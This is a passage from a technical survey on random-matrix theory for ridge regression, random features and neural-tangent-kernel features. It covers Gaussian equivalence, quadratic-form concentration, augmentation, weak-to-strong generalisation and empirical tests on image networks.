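Two steps in the older proofs do not work when the entries of the data matrix are dependent. The large-deviation bounds of Benaych-Georges and Knowles split xᵀAx into terms that involve independent entries, and Knowles and Yin prove their anisotropic law by replacing the entries of the data matrix with Gaussian ones.

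### Splitting the activation

The number g = fⱼᵀc is a standard Gaussian, so φ can be split into a constant, a linear part and a remainder:

φ(g) = μ₀ + μ₁g + r(g), with μ₀ = E φ(g) and μ₁ = E[gφ(g)].

By construction, r(g) has mean zero and is uncorrelated with g. Its variance is μ⋆² = E[φ(g)²] − μ₀² − μ₁². Since r(g) is also uncorrelated with every coordinate of c, no linear function of the raw input can predict it.

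Take two features whose weight vectors have inner product ρ. Their linear parts have covariance μ₁²ρ. The covariance of their remainders is at most of order ρ², and of order ρ³ if φ is an odd function. For random weights ρ is about 1/√d, so the remainders of different features are nearly uncorrelated. Apart from the constant, the features therefore have covariance

Σ ≈ μ₁²FFᵀ + μ⋆²I.

A Gaussian model with the same mean and covariance is

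x = μ₀·1 + μ₁Fc + μ⋆z,

where 1 is the vector of ones and z is standard Gaussian noise, independent of c. Gaussian equivalence is the claim that this model has the same test error as the nonlinear one. The formula for Σ is a statement about second moments that anyone can check. The claim that nothing beyond second moments matters is the unproved step, since r(g) is a deterministic function of the input and is not noise at all.

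### The sign function, worked through

For φ = sign, the coefficients are μ₀ = 0, μ₁² = 2/π ≈ 0.637 and μ⋆² = 1 − 2/π ≈ 0.363. The exact covariance of two sign features is (2/π)·arcsin ρ. At ρ = 0.07, a typical value for d = 200, replacing arcsin ρ with ρ changes the covariance by less than 0.1%.

Let the labels be y = cᵀθ + ε, with ‖θ‖ = 1 and σ² = 0.25, and choose weights as close to orthogonal as possible, which for p ≥ d means FᵀF = (p/d)I. Then Σ has d strong directions with variance μ₁²p/d + μ⋆² and p − d weak ones with variance μ⋆², much like the earlier strong-and-weak example. The signal lies entirely in the strong directions, but no linear combination of the features equals it exactly. The remainder has variance μ⋆²/(μ₁²p/d + μ⋆²) and acts as extra label noise.

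For d = 100, n = 200 and λ → 0, the general formula gives these test errors.

| Features p | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 400 | 2,000 | unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 1.25 | 1.24 | 1.23 | 2.10 | ∞ | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.45 |

The error falls slightly, rises to a peak at p = n and falls again. Unlike the white-noise curves, this one shows double descent for a fixed learning problem in which only the model size changes.

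Ordinary least squares on the 100 raw inputs has a test error of 0.50, so with enough features the random layer does better than no layer, even though the target is linear. The weak directions explain this. With unlimited features they act as a ridge penalty, and the model behaves like ridge regression on the raw inputs with

λ = (μ⋆²/μ₁²)·(d/n).

For the sign function this is 0.285, compared with an optimal value of 0.125. The error function erf is much closer to linear on the relevant range, with μ⋆ about 0.20, and gives 0.047.

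### The replica formula and the first proofs

Mei and Montanari proved the formula for ridge regression with random weights in 2019. In *Generalisation error in learning with random features and the hidden manifold model*, Gerace, Loureiro and colleagues used the replica method to derive a formula that also covers other losses, such as the logistic loss used for classification, and a wide range of weight matrices F, including deterministic ones. They call the derivation non-rigorous. It assumes a "balance condition", which keeps certain sums over products of the fitted weights and the entries of F from growing with the system size. They did not prove this condition but judged it by whether the resulting predictions matched simulations.

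Gerace and colleagues simulated the sign features and their Gaussian equivalent at d = 200 with the logistic loss, and the results for both agreed closely with the formula. With this loss, the test error peaks where the training classes first become linearly separable, not at p = n. When d is much larger than n, the peak is at about p = n/2. Gerace and colleagues also found that orthogonal weights give lower errors than independent Gaussian ones.

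Latourelle-Vigeant and Paquette (2023), in *Dyson Equation for Correlated Linearizations and Test Error of Random Features Regression*, proved a form of Gaussian equivalence for ridge regression with general activations and labels. They hold the training and test inputs fixed and treat only the weights as random. The p features are then independent of one another because each has its own weights, but the values of one feature at different inputs remain dependent. The theorem assumes that the norms of the training and test feature matrices stay bounded in expectation.

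### Quadratic forms without independence

If the weights are fixed and the examples random instead, the proof has to show that xᵀAx is close to tr(ΣA). When the activation's slope is at most ℓ, moving the raw input c by a distance t moves the feature vector x by at most ℓ‖F‖t. With A = R₋ᵢ/n, √(xᵀAx) then changes by at most ℓ‖F‖t/√(λn), because the eigenvalues of R₋ᵢ are at most 1/λ. By the Gaussian concentration inequality quoted in the first section, √(xᵀAx) stays within order 1/√n of its mean, and so does xᵀAx. The argument does not require the features to be independent, and the error is of the same order as for independent coordinates.

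Two works from 2026 take quadratic-form concentration,

|xᵀAx − tr(ΣA)| ≺ ‖A‖_F for every fixed matrix A,

as their main hypothesis, together with bounds on the moments of ‖x‖. They also require the eigenvalues of Σ to be bounded above and a positive fraction of them to be bounded below. The features must have mean zero, so one subtracts μ₀ first.

Fan and colleagues use this hypothesis to prove a local law for the Stieltjes transform of Σ̂, at the same resolution as the law of Knowles and Yin. To extend the result to the resolvent along a fixed direction at that resolution, they add a condition on the cumulants of x. Cumulants extend the covariance to products of three or more coordinates, and for a Gaussian vector they vanish beyond the second order. Roughly, the condition requires the higher cumulants to have more structure than a random array of numbers would. Fan and colleagues verify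 it for one random layer with Gaussian inputs if the activation's power series converges fast enough. The sine function meets this requirement, but max(t, 0), sign and erf do not. For polynomial activations of fixed degree, the inputs need only have independent entries with finite moments.

Ma and Misiakiewicz remove the cumulant condition. Their theorem covers random features of any fixed depth with activations of bounded slope, given weight matrices of bounded norm, because a composition of functions with bounded slope also has bounded slope. It also covers inputs drawn from any log-concave distribution, and a spin-glass model from physics that satisfies the concentration hypothesis but violates the cumulant condition. The sign function has a jump, so it is not among the activations for which they verify the hypothesis. The theorem of Latourelle-Vigeant and Paquette allows general activations,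 but only for ridge regression, so it does not explain the agreement that Gerace and colleagues found for sign features with the logistic loss.

Ridge regression at a fixed penalty does not need the cumulant condition, because its test error uses the resolvent at z = −λ, a fixed distance from the spectrum. Fan and colleagues show that in this range concentration alone gives uᵀRv up to an error ≺ n^(−1/2), and the normalised trace up to ≺ 1/n. The reduction from an anisotropic law to the bias formula, given earlier for independent coordinates, also works here, because multiplying x by a fixed bounded matrix preserves the concentration hypothesis. The stronger theorem gives finer results, for example that in regular parts of the spectrum no eigenvector of Σ̂ has a component much larger than n^(−1/2) along a direction fixed in advance. Ma and Misiakiewicz leave open what happens on domains that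 approach z = 0, in particular when p is close to n.

### Treating each example as a whole

Ma and Misiakiewicz prove the law with the zig-zag strategy, which Cipolloni, Erdős and Schröder introduced for other random matrices. They first prove it far from the spectrum, where this is easy, then extend it towards the spectrum in short rounds of two steps.

In the first step, the zig, a random process mixes a little Gaussian noise into every example while keeping its covariance equal to Σ. At the same time, the spectral parameter z moves towards the spectrum along a path chosen to cancel the leading effect of the noise on the resolvent, so the error bound still holds. This gives the law closer to the spectrum, but only for data with some Gaussian noise mixed in.

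The second step, the zag, keeps z where it is and removes the noise. Earlier proofs did this entry by entry and expanded the result in the cumulants of the entries, which is where dependent coordinates caused trouble. Ma and Misiakiewicz hold all examples but one fixed. By the Sherman–Morrison formula,

uᵀRu = uᵀR₋ᵢu − (uᵀR₋ᵢxᵢ)²/(n + xᵢᵀR₋ᵢxᵢ),

so the i-th example affects the left side only through one linear form and one quadratic form. The concentration hypothesis controls both: the square of the linear form is xᵢᵀAxᵢ for a suitable matrix A of rank one. Nothing else about the distribution of xᵢ matters.

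They then track a high moment of the error, E|uᵀ(R − B)u|^{2L}, where B is the deterministic equivalent, as the noise changes. Its rate of change is exactly a sum of n contributions, one per example. The leading parts cancel on average because the linear form has mean zero and the quadratic form has mean tr(ΣA). The remainder is small enough to absorb because each zag step undoes only the short zig step before it.

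### Where Gaussian equivalence fails

The remainder r(g) resembles noise only while the regression has too few examples to learn it. Its quadratic part is a combination of the d(d + 1)/2 products of pairs of coordinates of c. When n is proportional to d, the regression cannot learn that many separate directions, and they act as a penalty. It can learn them once n is proportional to d².

*When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (Wen, Hu et al., 2025) studies this regime, with p and n both of order d². Its Gaussian model has the same mean and covariance as the true features and signal, including the quadratic part, but still fails when the target depends on only a few directions of the input and either the training loss or the test loss is not the squared error.

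In ridge regression on all quadratic polynomials with the noiseless target ((uᵀc)² − 1)/√2, where u is a unit vector, the fitted function is a shrunken copy of the target plus a nearly Gaussian remainder. The copy is not Gaussian, however large d is, because it depends on the single number uᵀc. It is positive when |uᵀc| > 1, which happens for 32% of inputs, whereas a Gaussian variable with mean zero is positive for 50%. This difference affects a classifier's error rate but not the mean squared error, which depends only on means and covariances, and these match those of the Gaussian model. If the target instead spreads over many quadratic directions, the central limit theorem makes it nearly Gaussian.

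Wen and colleagues show the same pattern for random features in simulations with d = 50, n = 1,250 and the activation max(t, 0). They compare a target that depends on one direction with a random polynomial for which the Gaussian model makes identical predictions. These predictions are right for the random polynomial under all four combinations of quadratic and non-quadratic training and test losses, but for the one-direction target only when both losses are quadratic.

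So this failure leaves the ridge formula for mean squared error standing, though the quadratic-form step becomes less accurate. Fan and colleagues calculate that for the features cᵢcⱼ the variance of xᵀAx can be of order d‖A‖_F² instead of ‖A‖_F². With n of order d², the error in each qᵢ is then of order n^(−1/4) instead of n^(−1/2). It still vanishes in the limit, but too slowly for the sharp local law to hold. (There are also distributions on which the ridge formula itself breaks, even when n is proportional to d.)

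Keeping the few important directions as they are fixes this problem. In the quadratic example, Wen and colleagues keep the true target as one non-Gaussian feature and make all the others Gaussian. They prove that this kind of model gives the correct limiting training and test errors for random features with Gaussian inputs, weights drawn uniformly from the unit sphere, and a large class of losses and targets.

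### Test error under data augmentation

Practitioners often add altered copies of examples to a training set, such as rotated or noisy images. Leaving out one example while its copies stay in the data does not give a reliable estimate of test error, much as GCV fails when examples are correlated. Morisset and colleagues therefore leave out each example together with all its copies.

The estimator minimises (1 − a) times the training loss on the original examples, plus a times the average loss over all possible random copies, plus the ridge penalty. That average depends on an example's copies only through the mean v and covariance matrix Λ of their feature vectors. Each example then enters the resolvent through the pair (x, v), so a 2 × 2 matrix replaces the number 1 + qᵢ of the ordinary calculation. The average of Λ over examples is added to the ridge penalty.

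The result is easiest to read when the copies keep their labels and have the original features as their average (v = x), and when the target is linear in the features, with weights θ. The averaged fitted weights are then

θ̄ = (hΣ + aΛ̄ + λI)⁻¹hΣθ,

where Λ̄ is the mean of Λ and the number h plays the part of λ/κ. The test error is (1 + δ)·[(θ̄ − θ)ᵀΣ(θ̄ − θ) + σ²]. Without augmentation, 1 + δ is the familiar factor 1/(1 − df₂/n). Adding Gaussian noise of variance τ² to linear features gives Λ̄ = τ²I, so it has the same effect as raising λ by aτ². Other schemes penalise some directions more than others, and they help if those directions carry little signal.

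Morisset and colleagues prove that the actual and predicted test errors differ by

≺ λ^(−9/2)·n^(−1/2) + ‖θ‖·λ^(−7/2)·n^(−1/2),

for penalties no smaller than a constant times 1/n. The theorem also covers biased copies, altered labels and targets that the features cannot express. It assumes the following:

- The examples are independent, and every function of the raw input with slope at most one has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's.
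- The feature map has bounded slope, and p/n stays bounded.
- The statistics of the copies change smoothly with the example, and Λ has a bounded total variance over examples, summed over all its entries.

The last condition fails in some simple cases. If the scheme masks random coordinates of the raw input, Λ is diagonal with entries proportional to the squared coordinates. For white-noise inputs, the variances of these p entries add up to a multiple of p, which violates the condition. The condition can hold when the input variances fall off quickly.

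The bound is also uninformative at practical sizes, since the factor λ^(−9/2) is about 3 × 10¹³ at λ = 0.001. The case for using the formula there is empirical. Morisset and colleagues tested it at that penalty on MNIST, predicting the central 5 × 5 patch of each digit from the other 759 pixels. With raw pixels as features, the predicted errors were almost indistinguishable from the measured ones under added noise, random masking and a mixture of the two. With a nonlinear feature map, the predicted and measured errors differed near the peak. Augmentation helped most when examples were scarce, mainly by reducing variance.

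### Learning from a weaker model's labels

In 2023 Burns and co-authors fine-tuned a GPT-4-level language model on labels from a GPT-2-level model, and the stronger model outperformed its teacher. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalisation. Two theoretical papers from 2026 analyse when it happens in regression when a teacher fits noisy labels and a student then fits the teacher's predictions on fresh inputs.

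*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* gives the teacher and the student separate random features and ridge penalties. With the teacher held fixed, training the student is an ordinary regression problem with noiseless labels and the teacher's function as the target. The proof applies a deterministic equivalent to the student's data and then another to the teacher's.

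The earlier formulas show the mechanism in a simple case, where the student has unlimited features and unlimited inputs to learn from. In the earlier power-law example, the eigenvalues are k⁻², the true weights all equal 1 and σ² = 0.01. With 10,000 examples, an unpenalised teacher is on the noise plateau described earlier and has an excess error of 0.0102. This noise is spread over about 10,000 directions. A student with penalty λ multiplies the teacher's weight in direction k by k⁻²/(k⁻² + λ). At λ = 2 × 10⁻⁶, it keeps the first few hundred directions, where most of the signal lies, and removes most of the noise, so its excess error is 0.0022. If the teacher has four times as many examples and λ is smaller, the student's error halves.

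The general results concern these exponents for power-law spectra and targets. If the teacher is tuned to achieve the best possible exponent, the student cannot improve on it. If label noise dominates the teacher's error and the tuning is poor, a suitable student always improves the exponent, but if bias dominates, the student improves it only in some cases. The student can reach the optimal rate even when the teacher's error does not fall with more data.

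These results assume that quadratic forms in the eigenfunctions of the inputs, and in those of the random weights, concentrate with exponential tails. The evidence that the one-stage predictions hold without this assumption is numerical.

In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) remove the penalties. In their first setting, teacher and student are ridgeless linear regressions on the same p features, and the student differs only in the number m of inputs the teacher labels for it. For m ≥ p, the student copies the teacher exactly. For m < p, the student's weights are the projection of the teacher's weights onto the span of the m inputs.

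For white-noise inputs, the average excess error of the student is

(m/p)·e + (1 − m/p)·r²,

where e is the teacher's excess error and r² is that of always predicting zero. The student then beats the teacher only if the teacher is worse than useless. An uneven spectrum changes this, because the span of the inputs leans towards the high-variance directions and the projection can remove more noise than signal. For power-law spectra, Zeinalpour and Najafi calculate the values of m at which the student wins. Depending on the noise and the decay exponent, these form one interval, the whole range below p, or two separate intervals.

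Their second setting gives the student more random features than the teacher, still without a penalty. Depending on whether labelled inputs or features are scarcer, the student beats the teacher only for an intermediate number of labelled inputs or only when it has enough features. The derivations use Gaussian inputs and linear random features, so they do not depend on Gaussian equivalence and do not show what a nonlinear activation would change. In the two analyses, extra labels from the teacher generally help a student with a well-tuned penalty, but can eventually destroy the advantage of a student without one. Busbridge and co-authors reported a similar decline in 2025 when they trained language models on a growing number of teacher-labelled examples.

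## Features taken from trained neural networks

The theorems on random features assume random weights and inputs from a known family of distributions. A trained image classifier satisfies neither assumption, because its weights come from training and nobody can write down the distribution of natural images. Experiments are therefore needed to check whether the test-error formula describes its features. *More Than a Toy* (Wei, Hu and Steinhardt, 2022) reports a large test of this kind on residual networks, a standard family of image classifiers.

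### Regression on a network's gradients

The linear regression that approximates lazy training uses as its features x the derivatives of the network's output with respect to each weight, taken at the starting weights. Wei and colleagues computed these features for images. The inner products between these feature vectors form the empirical neural tangent kernel.

They took networks with 18 to 101 layers and five image datasets: Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Flowers-102 and Food-101. Some networks had random weights, and others were pretrained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, then given a new random output layer. The 101-layer network has 44 million weights, so the features of the 75,750 Food-101 images would form a matrix with 3.3 trillion entries. Ridge regression needs only the 75,750 × 75,750 kernel matrix, and diagonalising that once gives the fit for every λ. Because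 the output layer is random, they could treat each class as a separate regression with the same kernel.

Regression on these features works well as a classifier. On CIFAR-100, with a 34-layer pretrained network, it misclassified 19.0% of test images, compared with 15.9% for ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network and 33.9% for regression on the last layer's activations. On Food-101, the error rates were 21.3%, 15.3% and 33.7%, respectively.

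### How the estimates did

For each set of features, Wei and colleagues varied the sample size and the penalty and compared GCV with the measured test error. They summed squared error over classes, so always predicting zero gives an error of at most 1. More than 90% of the predictions had both relative and absolute errors of at most 0.09. GCV was nearly perfect when nλ was large and deviated slightly from the test error when nλ was small. At fixed nλ, it tended to improve as n grew. It stayed accurate at the best penalties, where the test error is many times the training error. It also did well on last-layer activations, both with more features than examples and with fewer.

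Wei and colleagues compared GCV with two other estimates. The norm-based one is ‖β̂‖/√n, which controls many classical generalisation bounds. The spectrum-based one comes from Dobriban and Wager's theorem, which assumes random weights β with equal variance in every direction. It has two free parameters, for signal strength and noise, and they fitted both to the measured test errors. This gave it an advantage that a practical estimate would not have.

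The table gives each estimate's correlation with the measured test error over all sample sizes and penalties, and then the exponent e in "error ∝ nᵉ" at the best penalty for each n.

| Features | Correlation, GCV | Correlation, spectrum only | Correlation, norm | Exponent, measured | Exponent, GCV | Exponent, spectrum only | Exponent, norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, random weights | 0.996 | 0.080 | −0.584 | −0.166 | −0.192 | −0.008 | +0.121 |
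| CIFAR-10, pretrained | 0.999 | 0.977 | −0.641 | −0.162 | −0.182 | −0.134 | +0.044 |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained | 0.996 | 0.846 | −0.507 | −0.124 | −0.124 | −0.070 | +0.166 |
| Food-101, pretrained | 0.979 | 0.718 | −0.483 | −0.099 | −0.085 | −0.035 | +0.188 |

The norm-based estimate rises with n in every row, while the test error falls. For nearly noiseless labels, the ridgeless weights β̂ are the projection of β onto the span of the training inputs, so their length can only grow towards ‖β‖ as n increases. In these experiments it grew faster than √n, with no sign of levelling off. Wei and colleagues conclude that it makes most sense to treat β as having infinite length, in which case any bound that contains ‖β‖ is useless.

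Several other analyses require the sample covariance to be close to the true one. Wei and colleagues show that κ/λ must then be below 2. GCV estimates test error by multiplying the training error by (κ/λ)², so these analyses cover only models whose test error is less than about four times their training error.

### The theorem and its hypothesis

Wei and colleagues also prove that GCV converges to the test error, on the condition that the features obey a local random-matrix law. Write Δ for the error scale

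Δ = n^(−1/2+o(1))·(1/κ)·√(dκ/dλ).

The law holds on a set S of positive penalties if, for every non-random vector v with vᵀΣv ≤ 1,

|(1/n)·tr(XXᵀ/n + λI)⁻¹ − 1/κ| ≲ Δ and |λvᵀRv − κvᵀ(Σ + κI)⁻¹v| ≲ Δ,

uniformly over λ in S. The sign ≲ hides a constant factor and allows failure with probability below any power of 1/n, for large n. The theorem also requires the law for the transformed inputs (I + tΣ)^(−1/2)x, uniformly over |t| < 1/(2‖Σ‖), where ‖Σ‖ is the largest eigenvalue of Σ.

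Suppose that all this holds on the interval from λ/2 to 3λ/2, that the inputs have mean zero and that y = xᵀβ without noise. Then

|GCV(λ) − test error| ≲ n^(−1/2+o(1))·βᵀΣβ·[‖Σ‖/λ + (tr Σ/(nλ))^(3/2)].

The result assumes nothing about p/n or independence between coordinates. It depends on the size of β only through the signal variance βᵀΣβ, which is at most 1 for these labels, whereas the bias bound of Hastie and colleagues grows with ‖β‖².

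The proof starts from the fact that, for noiseless labels, GCV exactly equals κ̂² times the derivative of λβᵀRβ with respect to λ, where κ̂ is the estimate of κ from the kernel matrix. The law approximates λβᵀRβ by κβᵀ(Σ + κI)⁻¹β, and differentiating this approximation gives the general test-error formula. The second half of the proof shows that the formula is close to the actual test error, again by adding a small multiple of Σ inside the resolvent, and requires the law for the transformed inputs.

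To justify the differentiation, Wei and colleagues extend both functions to complex arguments, where they are analytic. If the functions differ by δ, their derivatives then differ by only about δ·log(M/δ), where M is a crude bound on the functions' size. Even an M as large as a power of n has little effect.

Adding a feature equal to √t times the noise, with weight 1/√t in the target, and letting t go to zero reduces the case of noisy labels to the noiseless one. The labels are then an exact linear function of the features, and ridge regression ignores the new feature in the limit. If the noise has mean zero given x and bounded moments, the reduction adds an error of the same order as Δ. If the noise is instead a nonlinear part of the target that depends on x, the general bound on the added error is of order σ/λ, which does not shrink with n.

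Even if the law holds, the theorem does not show that the formula predicts the actual error in the experiments. They used penalties proportional to 1/n, where the term ‖Σ‖/λ makes the bound grow like √n. The first half of the proof still applies at these penalties, so GCV still agrees with the formula, but the formula's agreement with the actual error is unproved. Wei and colleagues list a better bound for this range as an open problem.

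The law is a hypothesis about real features. Even the most general proof, by Ma and Misiakiewicz, requires quadratic forms to concentrate, which is also an assumption for the gradients of a trained network on photographs. Nobody can check the law directly either, because Σ and β are unknown.

Wei and colleagues tested one consequence of it. By the law,

yᵀ(XXᵀ + nλI)⁻¹y ≈ βᵀΣ(Σ + κI)⁻¹β,

and the right-hand side depends on n and λ only through κ. They plotted the left-hand side (times κ̂) against κ̂ for several sample sizes, and the curves nearly coincided for a range of networks and datasets. This is a real test, but only of the trace and the single direction β. It says nothing about most of the directions the law covers.

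The accuracy of GCV is also evidence, because GCV can fail badly. In the earlier example, each input has a single nonzero coordinate, the labels are noiseless, there is no penalty and γ = 2. The leverages differ widely between inputs, and GCV tends to zero while the true error is 0.61r². The network features evidently do not behave like that.

The fit covers only features that do not depend on the regression's training examples, because the networks were either random or pretrained on a different dataset. If a network learned its features from the same examples, xᵢ would no longer be independent of R₋ᵢ, and neither the law nor the leave-one-out argument would apply as it stands. The fit also covers only squared error. Wen and colleagues showed that even random features can depart from their Gaussian equivalent under other test losses. The misclassification rates above are measurements, and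 GCV did not predict them.

### Pretraining improves alignment

Wei and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of pretrained image features decay more slowly than those of features from random networks, so the pretrained features have a higher effective dimension. By the test-error formula, slower decay alone would raise the error. Pretraining helps by improving alignment, meaning how much of the target lies along the directions with large eigenvalues.

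To measure both effects, they assumed that the eigenvalues and squared weights follow power laws, ηₖ ∝ k^(−α) and βₖ² ∝ k^g. For noiseless labels and the best penalty, the theory then gives a test error proportional to n^(−(α−1−g)).

They used the local law again to estimate α, because the sample eigenvalues approach the true ones so slowly that their apparent slope depends on n. Without a penalty, tr(XXᵀ)⁻¹ ≈ 1/κ, and κ falls as n^(−α), so the slope of log tr(XXᵀ)⁻¹ against log n estimates α. The quantity yᵀ(XXᵀ + nλI)⁻¹y is roughly the sum of βₖ² over directions with ηₖ > κ. There are about κ^(−1/α) such directions, so the sum grows as κ^(−(1+g)/α), which gives g.

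| Features | α | g | Predicted exponent α − 1 − g | Measured exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, random | 1.657 | 0.462 | 0.195 | 0.166 |
| Fashion-MNIST, pretrained | 1.353 | 0.149 | 0.204 | 0.188 |
| CIFAR-10, random | 1.535 | 0.468 | 0.066 | 0.059 |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained | 1.270 | 0.089 | 0.181 | 0.162 |
| CIFAR-100, random | 1.482 | 0.466 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained | 1.257 | 0.128 | 0.128 | 0.124 |
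| Food-101, pretrained | 1.200 | 0.113 | 0.087 | 0.099 |

The predicted exponent is 3% to 17% too high in six cases and 12% too low in the seventh. In all three pairs, pretraining lowers both α, which hurts, and g, which helps, but it lowers g by more. On CIFAR-100, ten times as many images would cut the squared error by about 3% with random features and by about 25% with pretrained ones.

All the values of g are positive, so the squared weights grow along the spectrum, which is another sign that ‖β‖ is effectively infinite. These values also help explain why the spectrum-based estimate, which assumes g = 0, worked better in some cases than in others. It did best on pretrained CIFAR-10, where g is 0.089, and worst on random Fashion-MNIST, where g is 0.462.

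Two papers study alignment during training. In *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025), larger learning rates shifted the labels' alignment towards the kernel's leading eigenvectors but barely changed the normalised eigenvalues. The main experiments used a two-layer linear network, and others used a small vision transformer. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) studies a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic. The top five directions of the kernel at its output layer came to match the sine and cosine functions that the network uses for the task, and the match improved fastest around the point where the network began to generalise. Neither paper tests the error formula, but the results suggest that ordinary training changes the kernel in the same way as pretraining.

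### Tests since 2022

More recent work mostly tests fixed kernels, to find out how little one needs to know about the data. Canatar and colleagues diagonalised the kernel on the whole dataset. In *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) instead use a closed form for the eigenvalues and eigenfunctions. They consider kernels that don't change when both inputs are rotated together, and write such a kernel approximately as a power series in the inner product of the two inputs, with coefficients c₁, c₂ and so on (up to factorials). If the data have variance vᵢ along principal direction i, the proposed eigenvalue is c₁vᵢ for a linear function along i, c₂vᵢvⱼ for a product of directions i and j, and so on for higher degrees. The proposed eigenfunctions are Hermite polynomials, which are orthogonal for Gaussian data. A product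 of two high-variance directions can therefore have a larger eigenvalue than a single low-variance direction, in which case the kernel learns the product first.

Karkada and colleagues prove this form for Gaussian data in two limiting cases. For real images it is a conjecture, and how well it holds may depend on the setting. They used it to predict test-error curves on CIFAR-5m, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet, and how many examples a kernel needs to learn given polynomials of ImageNet images, including constant factors. The theory also predicted the order in which ordinary networks, which learn their own features, learned the polynomials.

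Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, apply the same approach to a task usually given to transformers. Each input is a "context" of seven example pairs (x, y) from a noisy linear rule in five dimensions, followed by an eighth x, for 47 numbers in all. The model must predict the eighth y. All training contexts come from a pool of 16 rules. The best predictor for the training distribution infers which of the 16 rules generated the pairs, while the best predictor for new rules is ridge regression on the seven pairs.

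The kernel's predicted error matched the measured error up to 50,000 contexts, the largest number that was feasible to run. The theoretical curves continue to 10¹² contexts. As the number of contexts grows, the kernel first learns the average rule. Then it learns terms of degree three, products of an example input, its output and the final input, which approximate the ridge solution. After that it learns higher-degree terms, which depend on the particular 16 training rules. The error on new rules falls and then rises, while the error on the training rules keeps falling. A GCV estimate from the training contexts would miss the rise, because it estimates error on the distribution those contexts came from.

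The theory agrees qualitatively with experiments on transformers but does not predict their error curves. When Turnbull and Simon removed the higher-order statistics of the training rules but kept the number of rules fixed, the transformers memorised substantially later, as the kernel theory suggests.

*Generalization in Representation Models via Random Matrix Theory* (2025) proves a formula for the limiting ridge error of any fixed representation whose features satisfy a concentration assumption. It uses the formula to show that linear echo state networks (recurrent networks with fixed internal weights) behave like ridge regression on inputs weighted exponentially by recency. *Training NTK to Generalize with KARE* (2025) trains the tangent kernel itself to minimise the kernel alignment risk estimator, which is another form of GCV. The theorem of Wei and colleagues does not cover this use,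 because training on the estimate makes the features depend on the labels.

None of these works tests the formula on features from a large language model, so the numerical evidence for trained features comes mainly from residual networks and image labels.

### Why linear regression describes networks at all

In every experiment where the predictions matched the measured error, the model was a linear regression by construction. Ordinary network training produces similar curves, with double descent and power laws, but these need a separate explanation. One candidate is lazy training, in which the network stays near its linear approximation. Fine-tuning beat regression on the gradients by only 1.4 to 6 percentage points on four datasets, so lazy training is a fair first approximation for pretrained networks. It does not explain where the pretrained features came from.

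Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician who moved into AI safety research, offers a different explanation, which applies even when features change. Vaintrob, in *Dmitry Vaintrob's Shortform*, makes four assumptions:

- Locally, a network's computation splits into many features, each in its own low-dimensional linear subspace, which the network then processes separately or in small groups.
- Within such a subspace the data are fairly smooth in most directions.
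- The target is locally close to linear there.
- Many weight updates noticeably change the output only for a small cluster of similar inputs, as when a language model learns to complete "Barack" with "Obama".

Under these assumptions, an update is a small linear regression that fits a nearly linear function to a cluster of points in a nearly flat, low-dimensional space. The first assumption matters most because any realistic number of random data points in a high-dimensional space lie far apart, so they hardly form clusters of similar inputs.

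Vaintrob calls this a hot take and is not confident that it is right, but says that the comparison with linear regression has worked at least for fairly shallow networks on tasks like MNIST or modular addition. The likely prediction is that a network resembles a collection of different regressions at several levels of granularity more than a single regression. Vaintrob would be more confident if a real learning problem showed the kind of scaling that Ari Brill derives for data with a fractal structure.

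The replies were mostly friendly, but one comes close to an objection. It connects linear features to exponential families, the distributions that a fixed set of averages describes completely. The simplest case is the Gaussian, described by its covariance. But adding hierarchical structure can produce distributions outside these families, such as a mixture of Gaussians, which linear regression alone therefore cannot describe. The reply also suggests making the locality assumption precise through the regions of input space where a network with max(t, 0) activations is linear.

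A harder problem is that the account does not yet explain how the small regressions add up. Each would have its own number of features and examples, and so its own peak at n = p. If those peaks fell at different total sample sizes, the sum could easily be smooth. They would need to line up to produce the single sharp peak that some networks show.

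## Data on which the standard formula is wrong

The derivation of the test-error formula replaces xᵀAx with tr(ΣA) for each training example, where x is the example's input and A depends only on the other examples. If this approximation fails for the data, the formula can be wrong even when Σ, β and σ² are known exactly. With some other data, the formula still predicts the mean squared error correctly, but predictions for other losses are wrong. With still other data, the test error matches the formula on nearly every training set but is enormous on a few.

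### Inputs with a random overall scale

Let each input be x = ξz, where z has independent standard Gaussian entries and ξ is a separate random number with E[ξ²] = 1. Statisticians call such data a scale mixture, or elliptical data when z has a general covariance. Stock returns are the usual example, because almost every price moves more than normal on a turbulent day. El Karoui (2009) studied such data in *Concentration of measure and spectra of random matrices*, partly because of its relevance to portfolio choice. One year of daily returns on the S&P 500 stocks gives roughly 250 examples with 500 features, which is well inside the range where random-matrix formulas matter.

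The features of x are uncorrelated with variance one, so Σ = I. If ξ is bounded, every fixed weighted sum uᵀx also has tails no heavier than Gaussian ones, so an analyst who checks single features or single combinations will see little wrong. But, as Fan and colleagues point out, well-behaved sums do not guarantee that quadratic forms concentrate. Because x = ξz, we have xᵀAx = ξ²zᵀAz ≈ ξ²·tr(A), whereas the quadratic-form step replaces xᵀAx with tr(A). The relative error is ξ² − 1, which does not shrink as n and p grow.

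The repair is to keep ξ² in the calculation. Take p < n and no penalty, so that there is no bias and the excess test error is σ²t, with t = tr[(XᵀX)⁻¹]. Let X₋ᵢ be X without row i, and qᵢ = xᵢᵀ(X₋ᵢᵀX₋ᵢ)⁻¹xᵢ. The leverages qᵢ/(1 + qᵢ) sum to exactly p. The quadratic-form step is still valid for zᵢ, so qᵢ ≈ ξᵢ²t, and dividing the sum by n gives

E[ξ²t/(1 + ξ²t)] = γ.

If ξ is always 1, the solution is the usual t = γ/(1 − γ). Otherwise it is larger, because ξ²t/(1 + ξ²t) is concave in ξ², so its average is less than t/(1 + t).

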